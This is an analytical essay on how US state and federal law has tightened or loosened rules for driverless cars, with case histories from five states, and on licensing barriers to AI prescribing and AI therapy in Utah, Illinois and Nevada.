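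The lobbying is evidence of how unions and companies read the law. If driverless taxis could already operate in practice where the law doesn't mention them, unions would have little reason to block a statute confirming that, and companies would have little reason to spend money on passing one. Unions seem to regard having no law as a fairly good outcome. In Washington, DC, the city council has been considering a bill that would cap the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile. The president of a Teamsters local opposed even that bill, presumably because it would still allow robotaxis to operate.

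However, the two sides are also fighting over what a statute should contain. The Minnesota bill that Waymo supported would have barred cities from regulating driverless cars, and the Teamsters want cities to keep that power. A company confident that driverless cars were already legal might still lobby hard for such a bill, because it would prevent cities from restricting the cars later.

### Why the comparison cannot settle cause and effect

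The pattern in the map is striking, and the obvious explanation is that permissive statutes bring the cars. There are at least two others.

Companies may decide where they want to launch and then lobby for a statute there. Six of the seven states on Axios's list of failures, all but Virginia, contain a city on Waymo's list. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes a wider strategy in which firms can pick places with favorable rules, develop there, and then press other places to change their rules to match. States also compete for business, and legislators point to neighboring states that might take it from them.

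Reverse causation weakens the permissive view only somewhat. If Waymo already wants to operate in Portland but will not carry passengers without a driver until it has a legal path, the law still controls when the service starts. The lists also allow a comparison limited to places where the company evidently wants to operate. Of Waymo's 30 cities, 19 are in states that allow deployment in general, and it serves 15 of those and none of the other 11.

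That comparison is better than one across all fifty states, but it is still not an experiment. States whose legislators welcome driverless cars are also likely to have friendly mayors, weaker taxi and trucking unions, and responsive regulators. Any of these could attract a company without the statute.

The remaining possibility is that something else, usually said to be weather, explains both the laws and where the cars run. Most of the cities Waymo serves are warm, and it has been slower to reach places with heavy snow. A Waymo representative told Government Technology that the company was still validating its system for driving in snow and ice, but that Minneapolis met another of its criteria because it is a dense urban area.

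Weather and market size may explain why Fargo has no robotaxis although North Dakota allows them, and they may have delayed service in Minneapolis, Chicago and Detroit. But they don't explain the whole pattern well. Denver has snow, yet robotaxis there took their first public riders in September 2026. Portland and Seattle have mild winters, and New Orleans is at least as warm as Houston. New York, Chicago and Washington, DC, are large, dense markets.

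One state's rules can also affect what companies do in other states, which makes comparisons between states less reliable. When California ordered Waymo off its freeways in November 2026, the company paused freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the law had not changed. Comparing California with Texas to measure the effect of California's rules would have missed this, because Waymo paused freeway rides in both states.

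A study of how these laws affect testing or investment would have to account for all of this, and Mallinson and colleagues present such a study as future work. Their research agenda would use differences between states to study how AI policy affects businesses, and they use driverless cars to show how far state rules have diverged. They cite earlier research finding that conflicting rules raise compliance costs, and note that investors worry about whether young driverless car companies can expand across state lines. Neither point is an estimate of how many test miles or investment dollars a given statute brings to a state or drives away.

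A convincing estimate would need to track test miles, staff or investment in a state before and after its law, and compare them with those in similar states that seriously considered a law but did not pass one. The states where bills failed in 2026 could eventually serve as that comparison group. Following a single state over time is simpler and has the advantage that the state's climate and city sizes change little between legislative sessions.

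## How five states' driverless car laws changed over time

California, Arizona, Florida, Texas and New York have each changed their rules on driverless cars at least once since 2012, so in each state one can compare what a company could lawfully do just before and just after a change. Before these changes, only New York had a general law with a rule that clearly impeded driverless cars.

### California's permit requirement

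Google began testing self-driving cars on California's public roads in 2009 without a permit, but with a person in the driver's seat. By the time it announced the project in October 2010, the cars had driven about 140,000 miles. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2012), the state had numerous rules on operating vehicles during these tests but did not require a person to drive them.

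Google supported SB 1298, the 2012 California bill that ended this freedom. Two carmakers' associations opposed it. Carmakers feared lawsuits over cars that someone else had converted to drive themselves, and wanted the bill to protect them explicitly. Florida had just given them that protection, but the final text of the California bill does not include it.

The committee's staff also suggested removing the provisions that could lead to cars with nobody in the driver's seat. They expected a future legislature to authorize driverless operation once the technology was proven. That advice is hard to reconcile with their account of existing law, under which nobody needed authorization. Like the Florida staff who called Nevada the only place where such cars were legal, they seem to have assumed that a new technology needs a statute to permit it.

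The June 2012 draft of California's bill would have banned cars from operating with an empty driver's seat until federal or state standards existed or until January 1, 2017, whichever came first. Legislators dropped the 2017 expiry date, and the final version keeps a driverless car off the road until the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves it. The Assembly passed that version by 51 votes to 25, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2012).

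That change mattered because the DMV was slow to write its rules. SB 1298 left the existing law in place until 120 days after the department adopted its rules. The department filed its testing rules on May 19, 2014, and they took effect on September 16 (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.00*). From that day, a car could lawfully run in autonomous mode on a public road only as the statute and the rules allowed, and the rules allowed only tests with a driver in the seat. The legislature had required the remaining rules by January 1, 2015, but those for cars with no driver aboard did not take effect until April 2018.

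In 2012 the state's legislature found that no law prohibited driverless operation, but it was later illegal for about three and a half years. The June draft would have ended the ban on empty driver's seats at least fifteen months earlier, though companies would still have had to submit an application.

In 2016 California legislators had to pass a separate statute to let the Contra Costa Transportation Authority test vehicles with no driver in the seat and no steering wheel or pedals. Under the statute, *Section 38755* of the California Vehicle Code (2023), the vehicles must stay below 35 miles per hour and may run only at a former naval weapons station and one business park. If the legislature's 2012 finding was right, the authority could have run these tests without permission before SB 1298.

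### Uber's cars in San Francisco

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos into its San Francisco ride service without a testing permit, each with a safety driver behind the wheel. The definition in SB 1298 covers technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Uber argued that its cars still needed monitoring, so they were more like Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance feature outside the statute.

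Uber's reading was weak. Every company testing an unfinished system has a person monitoring it, so under that reading hardly anyone would need a testing permit. But SB 1298 has a subdivision on tests in which a driver sits behind the wheel and monitors the car.

A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them.

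Uber could have stayed by getting a testing permit, which required $5 million of insurance, trained drivers, and reports of crashes and human takeovers. About twenty companies already had one, and Uber got its own in March 2017. The permit requirement therefore made supervised tests more burdensome but did not prevent them. Uber seems to have objected mainly to being covered by the rules at all.

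### Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

The DMV has much more power over driverless cars than over test cars with drivers. Smith and Wansley describe in *Regulating Robotaxis* how it used that power against Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. (Smith, the law professor who argued that automated vehicles were probably legal, also advises California.) Cruise had obtained all three of the state's permits, for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment, and it opened a robotaxi service in San Francisco in 2022. After one of its cars collided with a fire truck in August 2023, the department made Cruise cut its fleet in half.

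That October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car ran her over, stopped, and then moved again, dragging her underneath. Cruise described the initial collisions to regulators but left out the dragging. When the DMV learned of it, it suspended Cruise's deployment permit because it judged the cars unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every state. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

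In April 2026 the California DMV gave itself a wider choice of penalties. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets it limit a company's fleet size, hours, area, weather conditions or type of road without suspending the permit. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company can ask for a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

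Waymo's cars had driven into closed construction zones on freeways in the spring. Waymo paused freeway rides in May. It recalled 3,871 vehicles in June (Dnistran, *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*) and resumed the rides in late July, after software changes. On November 5, three of its cars entered another active closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

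On November 11 the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the company may not test or operate driverless cars on any freeway in the state until it shows that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Its taxis may still use ordinary streets. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so its position there is roughly the same as every company's between 2014 and 2018.

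The comparison with Cruise suggests that giving a regulator more enforcement power can sometimes leave a company with more freedom. Cruise lost its whole driverless service, while Waymo lost access to one type of road and kept providing more than half a million trips a week. The two cases aren't fully comparable, since Cruise had also misled the department. But a regulator that can only shut a company down or leave it alone will sometimes shut it down when a narrower order would have been enough.

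Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply, saying it wanted to evaluate its performance. It uses much the same software everywhere, so a fault found in Burlingame probably exists in Phoenix too. Lawyers may also have advised a pause because, if Waymo had continued elsewhere and a car had then killed a road worker, jurors would have heard that a regulator had already called the same behavior an imminent hazard.

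### What California could have done without SB 1298

General law would have given the state some of these powers anyway.

| Action | Source of the power | Without SB 1298 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revoking the registrations of Uber's cars | General registration law, applied to a marking rule for test vehicles | The DMV would have needed another ground |
| Suspending Cruise's deployment permit | SB 1298 | There would have been no permit to suspend |
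| Stopping Cruise's paid rides | The Public Utilities Commission's authority over companies that carry passengers | Still possible |
| Taking Waymo off freeways | SB 1298 and the 2026 rules | No direct equivalent |
| Waymo's recall | Federal vehicle safety law | Still possible |

On the day the DMV acted, the commission also suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver, but it would have had no authority over a company moving freight or testing empty cars. Prosecutors or city lawyers could have asked a court to stop a dangerous fleet as a public nuisance, but they would have had to prove their case before getting an order. SB 1298 gave the DMV the power to act within days and leave the company to prove that it had fixed the problem.

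A 2024 California statute also lets police send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, and the process started in July 2026. The state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes this as allowing officers to cite companies, but the rule attaches no fine to a notice. The company must pass the notice to the DMV, which can use it as evidence. Under California's *Vehicle code section 38752*, the company can contest a notice, which creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

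The April 2026 rules also lifted the department's ban on automated vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, which had kept driverless freight trucks out of the state. Manufacturers can now apply to test and deploy these vehicles, but they must complete 500,000 miles of testing at each stage. That is ten times the distance required for cars, though companies may drive most of it in other states.

### Arizona's two executive orders

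Arizona, by contrast, went without a statute for years. In August 2015 Governor Ducey ordered state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving cars on public roads. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so Ducey could not have waived a clear requirement for a human driver in the traffic code. But he could tell the officials who enforced the code to interpret it as allowing the cars. In October 2017 Waymo began running cars with nobody in the driver's seat in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix.

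Ducey issued a second order on March 1, 2018, which set conditions for cars with no human driver. MultiState's *Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as a response to a fatal crash, but the crash happened seventeen days after the order.

On March 18 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. According to the federal investigation, which Smith and Wansley summarize, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone and had about one second to react after looking up. The investigators criticized the driver, and they criticized Uber for assessing its risks poorly and supervising its drivers badly.

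Ducey then suspended Uber's tests. Smith and Wansley write that he "ostensibly" did so, which is apt because Arizona had not issued a testing permit that anyone could withdraw. Uber stopped, but it's unclear what would have happened if it had refused, as it first did in San Francisco. General law dealt with the death. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

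Smith and Wansley think regulators might have prevented the crash by asking Uber how it kept its drivers attentive. California asked for something close to this, because a company seeking a testing permit must certify that its drivers have clean records and have completed training. But Uber held a California permit when Herzberg died, so its process had not exposed the weakness either. Certifying that drivers were trained doesn't show that anyone checks whether they are watching the road.

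In October 2020, when Arizona still had no statute on driverless cars, Waymo opened its driverless service around Phoenix to the general public. The statute the state passed in 2021 largely codified the 2018 order. A company must give the state a plan for how police can deal with its cars, and a written statement acknowledging, among other things, that the cars can obey traffic law and reach a safe state if something goes wrong. Police can ticket the company.

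This history qualifies the pattern on the 2026 map, where neither Waymo nor Tesla runs a driverless service in a state without a specific law. The country's first driverless service open to the public began under an executive order and an ordinary traffic code. That supports Smith's claim that general law probably already allowed such services, as long as officials were willing to read it that way. The 2021 statute mainly made the permission harder to withdraw, because a new governor can cancel an executive order in a day but only the legislature can repeal a statute.

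The Arizona statute gives the state less power than California has. Arizona's transportation department can suspend the registration of a car that "is not in safe mechanical condition and endangers persons on the highway". It is debatable whether software that drives into a closed lane is a mechanical problem.

### Florida loosens its own rules

In 2016 Florida's legislature dropped the two conditions its 2012 act had placed on tests, a human in the vehicle and $5 million of insurance. The act no longer distinguished tests from ordinary use. The car still had to alert its operator if the technology failed and be able to stop by itself if the operator did not take control.

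The 2019 act removed that last human role by allowing fully autonomous vehicles to run without a human operator. It also treats the driving system, when engaged, as the operator under traffic law. This settled a question left by the 2012 act, which defined the operator as whoever "causes" the technology to engage. The act bars local governments from imposing their own requirements on the cars, and companies that carry passengers need $1 million of liability cover.

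Seven years of amendments returned Florida law to roughly what legislators thought it was before they started. Companies can now run empty cars on public roads, as they could in early 2012 if the legislature was right then that no law prohibited it. They have gained legal certainty and protection from city regulation, but they must also meet an insurance requirement that ordinary drivers do not face.

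Florida's first act required a human to be present, but this probably held no one back because no company was ready to run empty cars there between 2012 and 2016. California's ban had more effect because Google was based there and was developing a car that would drive with nobody at the wheel.

### Texas before and after Tesla's launch

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype car with no steering wheel or pedals. Texas then had no statute on automated driving. The same ride on a public road would have been illegal in California, Google's home state.

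Texas passed its first driverless car statute in 2017. It provided that an automated vehicle could operate with no human aboard, and treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic law. A car needed only a recording device, ordinary insurance, compliance with federal standards and the ability to obey traffic law. The act also barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules.

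The permission mostly confirmed that Google could do what it had already done when it carried Mahan through Austin. The bar on other rules was the larger change. It meant that Austin could not do what Minneapolis tried to do in 2026, and that no Texas agency could set up a permit system like California's unless the legislature changed the law.

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, with invited riders and an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. The company needed no state authorization. Two days earlier, Governor Greg Abbott had signed a new law, SB 2807, that would take effect in September. A group of Democratic legislators had asked Tesla to wait until then but could not require it to.

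Texas's SB 2807 took effect in September 2025, and its requirement that commercial driverless operators hold a state authorization began to apply in 2026, after the department had written its rules. The act tightened the law. Commercial driverless operation without an authorization had been lawful and became a misdemeanor, and the state could for the first time suspend or revoke a company's right to operate. But the act also limited the department's ability to refuse or suspend an authorization, so the department had little power to keep a company out. Tesla began running cars in Austin with no monitor aboard in January 2026 and has since expanded to other Texas cities.

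### New York's hand on the wheel

New York's vehicle law requires anyone operating a motor vehicle to keep at least one hand, or a prosthetic device, on the steering mechanism whenever the vehicle is moving. Its drafters were not thinking about computers, but it is the clearest example among the five states of a general law that forbade automated driving. It rules out both an empty driver's seat and the kind of test Google ran in California, in which a person sat behind the wheel and let the car steer.

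A 2017 New York statute created an exception for tests, provided that a licensed person was in the car, the company had $5 million of insurance, and the state police directly supervised the tests. According to MultiState, these restrictions made testing impractical. Cruise announced that year that it would test in Manhattan but never did. Waymo became the first company to test automated cars in New York City under the city's own permit rules, and did so until its permits expired in 2026.

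The 2017 statute is therefore a permissive AI-specific law, because it allowed something that general law prohibited. It is also one of the most restrictive laws in the country. Someone who looked only at its conditions would count it as evidence that AI statutes burden developers, and would miss that the general law was stricter.

In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed robotaxi pilot programs. According to Vital City's *On what conditions should New York welcome robotaxis?*, companies would have needed the approval of local communities, and the plan excluded New York City. Hochul withdrew it in February. Ducey could open Arizona's roads to driverless cars by executive order because no Arizona law clearly prohibited them. Hochul needed the legislature because a governor cannot waive the rule that drivers keep a hand on the wheel. A clear prohibition in general law makes it harder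 for officials to help a technology they favor.

### Federal standards written for a driver

All five states leave vehicle equipment mostly to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and several of its standards are written for vehicles with a human driver. Its car brake standard, for example, requires a foot control.

In 2015 Google asked NHTSA how federal safety standards applied to a car with no controls for a human. NHTSA replied in February 2016 that it would treat the driving system as the "driver" for several of the standards. It could not use interpretation to remove the requirement for a foot-operated brake, because the text specifies foot control. The contrast between Arizona and New York is similar. An agency can interpret a flexible word like "driver" broadly, but a rule that mentions a specific body part has to be changed.

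Google's prototype faced far fewer equipment standards because it was a low-speed vehicle, limited to 25 miles per hour. Waymo's taxis comply because they are ordinary cars with added sensors and computers, and they still have a steering wheel and pedals, which nobody uses during a ride. As Smith and Wansley explain, a company that puts its software into a compliant car needs no exemption.

A company that wants to build an unconventional car can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for an exemption from federal safety standards. The main type covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, enough for a trial but too few for a national business. In 2020 Nuro became the first company to get one for an automated vehicle, a small delivery robot with no mirrors or ordinary windshield. General Motors asked for exemptions for cars without steering wheels but withdrew its requests after long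 delays. In August 2025 the agency gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations.

NHTSA can also rewrite the standards, and has done so for some rules on protecting occupants. The standards and the agency's recalls and crash-reporting orders for automated vehicles all rest on the 1966 vehicle safety act. Federal regulators have therefore tightened and loosened the rules for driverless cars without a federal AI-specific statute. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would create one and displace some state rules.

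Federal equipment law restricts developers in every state, including the most permissive ones. Arizona and Texas can allow empty cars on their roads, but they can't allow manufacturers to sell cars without brake pedals.

### Which changes tightened and which loosened

The five histories include ten statutes. The table compares each with the law in force just before it.

| Statute | Effect | What it changed |
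| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida 2012 | Tightened | Added a human-presence rule for tests and $5 million of insurance |
| California 2012 | Tightened | Required permits, and barred driverless cars until the DMV wrote rules |
| California 2016 | Loosened | Let one public body test without a driver, despite the 2012 act |
| Florida 2016 | Loosened | Dropped the main conditions of the 2012 act |
| New York 2017 | Loosened | Allowed supervised tests despite the hand-on-wheel rule |
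| Texas 2017 | Loosened | Confirmed driverless operation and barred city and agency rules |
| Florida 2019 | Loosened | Removed the human operator and barred local rules |
| Arizona 2021 | Little change | Turned an executive order into a statute |
| California 2024 | Tightened | Let police send notices to companies |
| Texas 2025 | Tightened | Required state authorization for commercial driverless service |

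Of the ten statutes, five loosened the law, four tightened it and one changed little. The five-to-four count overstates the support for the view that AI statutes are mainly permissive, because the California and Florida acts of 2016 only removed restrictions that earlier AI-specific statutes had created, and the Florida act of 2019 partly did the same. Only New York's statute lifted a clear prohibition in general law, and it lifted very little of that prohibition.

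Agencies and governors also made important changes without a new statute. California's DMV ended the state's ban on driverless cars with its 2018 rules. In 2026 it allowed self-driving heavy trucks and tightened its supervision of all the companies it regulates. In Arizona, Governor Ducey's orders did more for driverless taxis than the statute that followed them.

These five states also had the most eventful histories, not the most typical ones. A tally of all 25 states that allow deployment in general would probably include more statutes like the Texas act of 2017, passed in states where nobody had yet tried to run a driverless car.

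## AI prescribing and AI therapy, where licensing law already says no

New York's hand-on-the-wheel rule was unusual among driverless car laws, but every state has a comparable rule for medicine. Diagnosing patients, treating them or prescribing drugs without a license is unlawful even if the advice is excellent, so a company that wants its software to prescribe is prohibited from doing so by default.

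### What a license covers

Prescribing is the clearest case. State and federal laws reserve it for licensed professionals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Therapy is harder to define because much of it is conversation, and friends, priests and self-help writers also try to make people feel better. Licensing laws restrict who may use titles such as "psychologist" and define what counts as practicing the profession, but the definitions are open to dispute.

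Chatbots that discuss health without claiming to treat anyone fell into this gap. For example, the New York start-up Doctronic had a free chatbot that let people describe a condition and get information about it. The chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats by the time the company applied to Utah for permission to renew prescriptions, and the resulting agreement does not cover it. Companies in this position usually tell users that they provide information and not medical care, and Doctronic's terms of service stated that using it creates no doctor-patient relationship. A regulator could still classify what the chatbot does as medicine, so the business was probably lawful but carried some risk. Doctronic couldn't argue that sending a prescription to a pharmacy was only providing information.

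### How Utah grants relief

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 through SB 149 and gave it a regulatory sandbox to run. After a company submits a safety plan, the office can sign an agreement that relaxes specific rules for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can do this only with the agency that regulates the industry, which for doctors and therapists is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

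Zach Boyd, the office's director, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that a product may lack a legal route because the law is ambiguous or because it forbids the product. Earlier agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

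SB 149 did not make AI prescribing lawful. It let officials do that for one company at a time.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025 and opened the service in January 2026. A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The software checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is working. If it approves the renewal, it sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription to a pharmacy. It must pass unclear cases to a doctor, and it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The list of about 190 eligible drugs excludes controlled substances and injectables. The fee is $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

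Utah relaxed section 58-1-501(1) of its code, which makes it unlawful to practice a licensed profession without a license. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, the licensing division will not enforce that section against Doctronic's prescription renewals while the company keeps to the terms. The division also relaxed parts of the telehealth law, including a rule against prescribing to a new patient based solely on an online questionnaire or the patient's own account of their history. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorized, so a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who never dealt with the patient.

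This permission is narrow because only one state agency has agreed not to enforce certain rules, and federal law still applies in full. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's does. The company regards its service as medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but that could change.

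The agreement also doesn't stop anyone who is harmed from suing. But it doesn't settle who is responsible, and those who might be include the company and the doctor named on the prescription. Michelle Mello of Stanford called the contract murky on Doctronic's accountability for injuries, TechTarget reported.

Doctronic's own terms of service went further, stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written that May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause, no longer applying the cap to renewals, and removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. For certain blood thinners, it proposed screening questions before every refill and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. The office could propose these changes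 four months into the pilot because it can renegotiate or cancel an agreement, whereas a legislature would have had to amend a statute.

### The first results

In Doctronic's published results for the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed the disputed ones, which brought the share accepted by at least one doctor to 97%. The software declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in nearly a third of those.

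The sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients it needlessly turns away, but it would probably also produce more approvals that a doctor would question.

After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). An outside team had also found ways an attacker might exploit the system. After seven months, doctors still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the software had not yet prescribed alone.

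### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health, also based in New York, began a one-year pilot that goes further by letting its AI issue a first prescription, for mild to moderate acne. An adult in Utah pays $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and takes a face scan from five angles. The AI may choose only topical drugs, and a human clinician handles anything else, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The underlying obstacle is again that practicing medicine requires a license.

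The two agreements loosen supervision in similar stages. The figures for Nolla come from the company's announcement, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI may do | Renew an existing prescription | Issue a first prescription |
| Drugs | About 190 maintenance drugs | Topical acne treatments |
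| Doctors approve each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors each |
| Doctors review each one afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Second stage, up to 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% of renewals a month | 10% a month, plus every side effect or escalation |
| Test for moving on | Benchmarks with no pass mark in the agreement | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written state approval |

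Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have missed Nolla's 95% target, although it would have passed if the second doctor's opinion counted.

Officials seem to have learned from the earlier contract. Doctronic's year started when the parties signed, about ten weeks before the first patients, whereas Nolla's starts when the product becomes available. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

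Nolla's contract, the newer of the two, may be worse for patients in one respect. Doctronic's preserves any legal remedy for anyone harmed, while Nolla's preserves remedies for people who are physically harmed, under laws that the agreement does not waive, "except as related to the relief granted". A court might read that exception as preventing a patient from relying on the AI's lack of a license.

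### Doctors' objections and the case for access

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. In its April letter, the board argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or spent years on a treatment that no longer works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board learned of the pilot only after it had started.

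Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. This addressed the complaint about the first stage but not the complaint about later stages, when the doctor's approval is no longer required. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and it included board members in developing the Nolla pilot.

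The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, made a better argument about evidence. It wrote that agreement rates alone cannot establish that a tool is safe to use without supervision. It asked for independent tests of whether the software misses significant problems. A doctor who reviews only the information the AI gathered may agree with it and still miss whatever it failed to ask about. For example, a pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing a blood pressure drug.

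Developers argue that many patients would otherwise get no doctor at all. Doctronic's proposal cites shortages of primary care doctors in all but five of Utah's counties, and the state's memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. The memorandum also links patients' failure to take prescribed medicines to around 125,000 US deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of that failure to the difficulty of getting a prescription. Some of that difficulty is cost, which faster renewals won't fix.

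Utah's officials also pointed out that existing practice is far from ideal. Pharmacists in Utah may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and busy clinics often approve renewals after little individual review. But the officials concede in the same memorandum that recent test results matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic handles. The acne pilot is easier to defend on safety grounds because a wrongly prescribed cream usually does less harm than a wrongly prescribed blood thinner.

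### The therapy laws in Illinois and Nevada

Illinois and Nevada have prohibited much of AI therapy. Nevada's AB 406 took effect in July 2025 and Illinois's HB 1806 in August.

Illinois bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The definition covers services to diagnose, treat or "improve" someone's mental health, which could describe many apps. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and notes, but they need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes sessions. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions, and they must approve any treatment plan it drafts. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The act does not cover religious counseling, peer support or self-help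 materials that do not claim to be therapy.

Nevada's law focuses more on what companies claim. An AI provider may not claim that its system can provide professional mental health care or is a therapist, counselor or doctor. It also may not offer a system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional care if a human did it. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. Licensed professionals may not use AI to provide care directly to patients, and public schools may not use it to do the mental health work of counselors, psychologists and social workers.

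Licensing law already forbade some of this, but not all.

| Conduct | Before the 2025 laws | Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company sells a chatbot as a therapist | Probably unlawful | Unlawful in both states |
| A company offers a chatbot for stress or low mood and does not call it therapy | Doubtful | Still arguable, with more risk in both states |
| A licensed therapist lets an AI counsel clients between sessions | Probably lawful if the care was competent | Unlawful in both states |
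| A therapist uses AI for scheduling or notes | Lawful | Lawful, with some conditions |
| A general chatbot comforts someone who is upset | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

For a company that openly offered AI therapy, the AI laws mostly repeated an existing prohibition, and several of Illinois's older licensing acts already allowed penalties of up to $10,000 for unlicensed practice. But legislators wrote licensing acts for human practitioners, so a company could have argued that nobody was practicing when software provided the therapy. Nevada's law removes that argument by comparing the software with a human practitioner.

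The clearest new restriction is on licensed therapists. Before 2025, a psychologist could give clients a chatbot and be responsible for the results under ordinary professional standards. Developers can no longer sell supervised AI therapy through clinics in either state, even though a licensed human would be responsible for the patient.

### Which products left or changed

Slingshot AI blocked Ash, its mental health chatbot, for users in Illinois and urged them to contact their legislators. The company complained that the law shut out an app designed for mental health while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The criticism is fair because someone in Chicago who can't use Ash can still talk about their depression with ChatGPT, which doesn't present itself as a therapist.

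Earkick, another mental health app, changed its description in September 2025 from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". A company can comply with a rule about claims by changing a few words, and users may still get much the same conversation. Other companies changed nothing while they waited to see how regulators would interpret the laws.

Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, closed its app on June 30, 2025, the day before Nevada's law took effect. Its founder attributed the decision mainly to the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorization, so the older federal rules seem to have contributed more to the closure than either state's law did.

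### Waivers for some companies, bans for all

Utah's agreement with ElizaChat covers a mental health app for teenagers that schools can offer, while Nevada bars its public schools from using AI for that kind of counseling. Utah also passed a law in 2025 that allows mental health chatbots if, among other conditions, they disclose that they are AI and their suppliers do not sell users' health information. A developer could comply with that law without applying for a waiver.

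A waiver, by contrast, belongs to the company that obtains it. Doctronic cannot transfer its waiver without the office's consent, and a competitor that used an exact copy of its software to renew prescriptions in Utah would be practicing without a license. Doctronic wrote the safety protocol that became part of its agreement, and it has talked to regulators in Arizona about its service. A start-up without the money or contacts to negotiate its own agreement could reasonably see this arrangement as a privilege for companies that arrived first.

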